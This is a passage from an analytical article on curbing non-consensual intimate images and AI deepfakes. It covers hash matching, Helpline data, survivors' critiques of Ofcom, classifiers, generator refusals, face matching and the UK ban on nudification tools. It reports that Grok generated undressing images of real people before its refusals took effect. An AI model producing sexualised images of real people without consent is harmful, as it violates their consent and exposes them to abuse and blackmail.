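The Helpline reported 20,841 images for clients who came to it in 2025, and websites have removed over 94% of the images it reported that year. Helpline staff find and report these images themselves, so the removal rate shows that most websites respond to a request from a charity, though it is sometimes mistaken for evidence about hashes.

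The Helpline's records give a better idea of where hash matching would need to work. General pornography sites accounted for 26.8% of the places where clients' images appeared, and private channels such as email and direct messages for 19.6%. Public posts on Instagram and Facebook, both StopNCII partners, made up about 15%. These figures cover all intimate images, most of them real, and deepfakes may spread differently. They may also understate how often people try to post these images on Instagram and Facebook, if StopNCII had already blocked some of them.

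Even a count of blocked uploads would be hard to interpret, because if a hash never produces a match, the blackmailer may have been deterred or may never have intended to post the picture. Some adult sites have been adopting StopNCII since Ofcom's code took effect, which allows a better test. The Helpline could track the same client images across sites and compare how often they reappear before and after a site joins, with sites that haven't joined as a control.

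### Survivors who don't know an image exists

In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* (May 2026), Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope criticised the reliance on victims' reports. Their former partners had raped them while they were unconscious and recorded the abuse without their knowledge. Watts described women who only later realise what may have happened to them and feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. She wants websites and their moderators to take on that responsibility.

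Ofcom's Jess Smith replied that a woman would need to report an image only once, because every site covered by the measure could then use the hash. This would help someone who has been sending the same request to dozens of websites, but it doesn't resolve Watts's objection, which is about finding the first copy. Ofcom also conceded that compliance by technology companies was "not where we would want it to be".

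Watts and Stanhope's objection concerned real recordings, but it applies at least as strongly to deepfakes. A partner can secretly film a woman only when she is present, whereas a colleague can make a deepfake from a copy of her profile photo. Reporting can also go badly for victims, as 244 of the 320 Helpline clients who said they had gone to the police described a negative experience.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act may shift some of the work of submitting images away from victims. According to Mortimer, it requires NCII to be hashed and the hashes to be shared across the industry, and it creates a register of confirmed NCII. SWGfL is also helping charities in other countries submit verified hashes. If a moderator or a charity can submit an image's hash after finding it, the victim doesn't have to. Somebody still has to recognise that the image is non-consensual, though, and the first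 copy will already be online.

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, is more positive about Ofcom's measure and welcomes it for blocking images before they circulate. It wants the government to go further and turn Ofcom's guidance on the safety of women and girls into an enforceable code. Like the two survivors, Refuge wants companies to look for abuse without waiting for a complaint.

### Harm from images that nobody posts

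Some of the harm happens without any upload that a social network could check. The IWF has heard from girls who were terrified that their parents or friends would see photos that blackmailers had altered to make the girls look naked. Girls can use Report Remove to have such pictures blocked on participating platforms. This reduces the blackmailer's power, but he still has the file and can send it to a girl's parents in a private message.

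The Children's Commissioner for England found that some girls post less online to protect themselves from nudification, a precaution she compared to not walking home alone at night. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's survey, 60% of young people were worried that someone would use AI to make inappropriate images of them. Hash matching can't address this fear because the images they are worried about don't exist yet.

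It is unclear how many fakes stay private. Helplines can't count images that victims don't know about, so a better method would be an anonymous survey asking people whether they have made one and what they did with it. Since February 2026, it has been a crime under British law to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone.

### Measures that address new images

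#### Classifiers

The journalists sorted half a million Grok images with two AI models from outside the company, which is useful evidence that classifiers can catch new images on this scale. X could have run a similar check on each image before the account posted it. At about 490,000 images a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which the European Commission cites for Thorn's CSAM classifier, would have wrongly withheld fewer than 500 a day, a tolerable number.

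The main objection is that a classifier assesses an image's content, while the wrong is usually the lack of consent. A nudity classifier would have let most of the bikini pictures through, and one strict enough to stop them would also block holiday photos and swimwear adverts. The operator of an image editor could reduce this problem by withholding results in which a real person wears less than in the source photo.

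Classifiers can also run on a phone. In *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, the IWF urges swift action on nudity-blocking technology for teenagers' phones. Such technology could reach images in encrypted messages, which server-side checks can't, but it wouldn't affect an adult who runs a model on a desktop computer.

#### Refusing to undress or sexualise real people

A generator can refuse a request before it makes anything, which prevents both private and public harm. Grok's behaviour after 14 January shows that refusals can work quickly for the requests a company targets. It is hard to tell how much abuse they prevented, because X had already restricted the feature to paying users and the public outcry may have deterred some people.

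The leotards show why a rule that depends on particular garments is weak. A broader rule against sexualising real people would catch more, but it would also stop someone from editing a beach photo of herself, because the software usually can't tell whether the user is the person pictured. That is a minor loss, since she can use ordinary editing software instead, while the victim of a fake has no such alternative.

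#### Face matching

Face matching would compare the person in a photo with a register of people who have asked for protection. A new deepfake has a new hash but normally keeps the victim's face, because the maker wants others to recognise her. IWF analysts also depend on recognisable faces, since they can identify some AI images as fakes only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. A generator could refuse to make sexual images of anyone on the register, even from a clothed photo. A pornography site could use the register to find images the victim doesn't know about, which would answer Watts's objection better than a hash list can.

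It is uncertain how well this would work against nudification. Faces in generated pictures can be turned away or slightly changed, and comparing millions of pictures with a large register would produce false matches between people who look alike. Privacy is the more serious objection. A register of victims' faces would be far more sensitive than a list of PDQ hashes, because anyone who obtained it could use it to look for the women. An operator could avoid the register by requiring users to take a live selfie to prove they are the person in the photo before allowing a revealing edit, but every such user would then have to hand over a face scan.

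#### The UK ban on nudification tools

A ban on a tool targets its supplier, so in principle it prevents every image people would have made with it. The UK government announced such a ban in December 2025, and according to Ofcom's May statement, Parliament has decided to criminalise making or supplying AI tools that can produce intimate images. A separate law makes it illegal to adapt a model to produce CSAM or to distribute such a model. These laws can apply to people who share models for use at home, where a hash check on a service has no effect.

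The ban is too recent to judge its effect reliably. Its main weakness is that developers can sell nudification tools from abroad, which is why in February 2026 the IWF, NCMEC and other organisations called on governments everywhere to prohibit them. People can also keep using models they have already downloaded. It is also hard to define a nudification tool. An app that advertises undressing clearly counts, but a ban that covered only specialised apps would not have covered Grok, a general-purpose chatbot.
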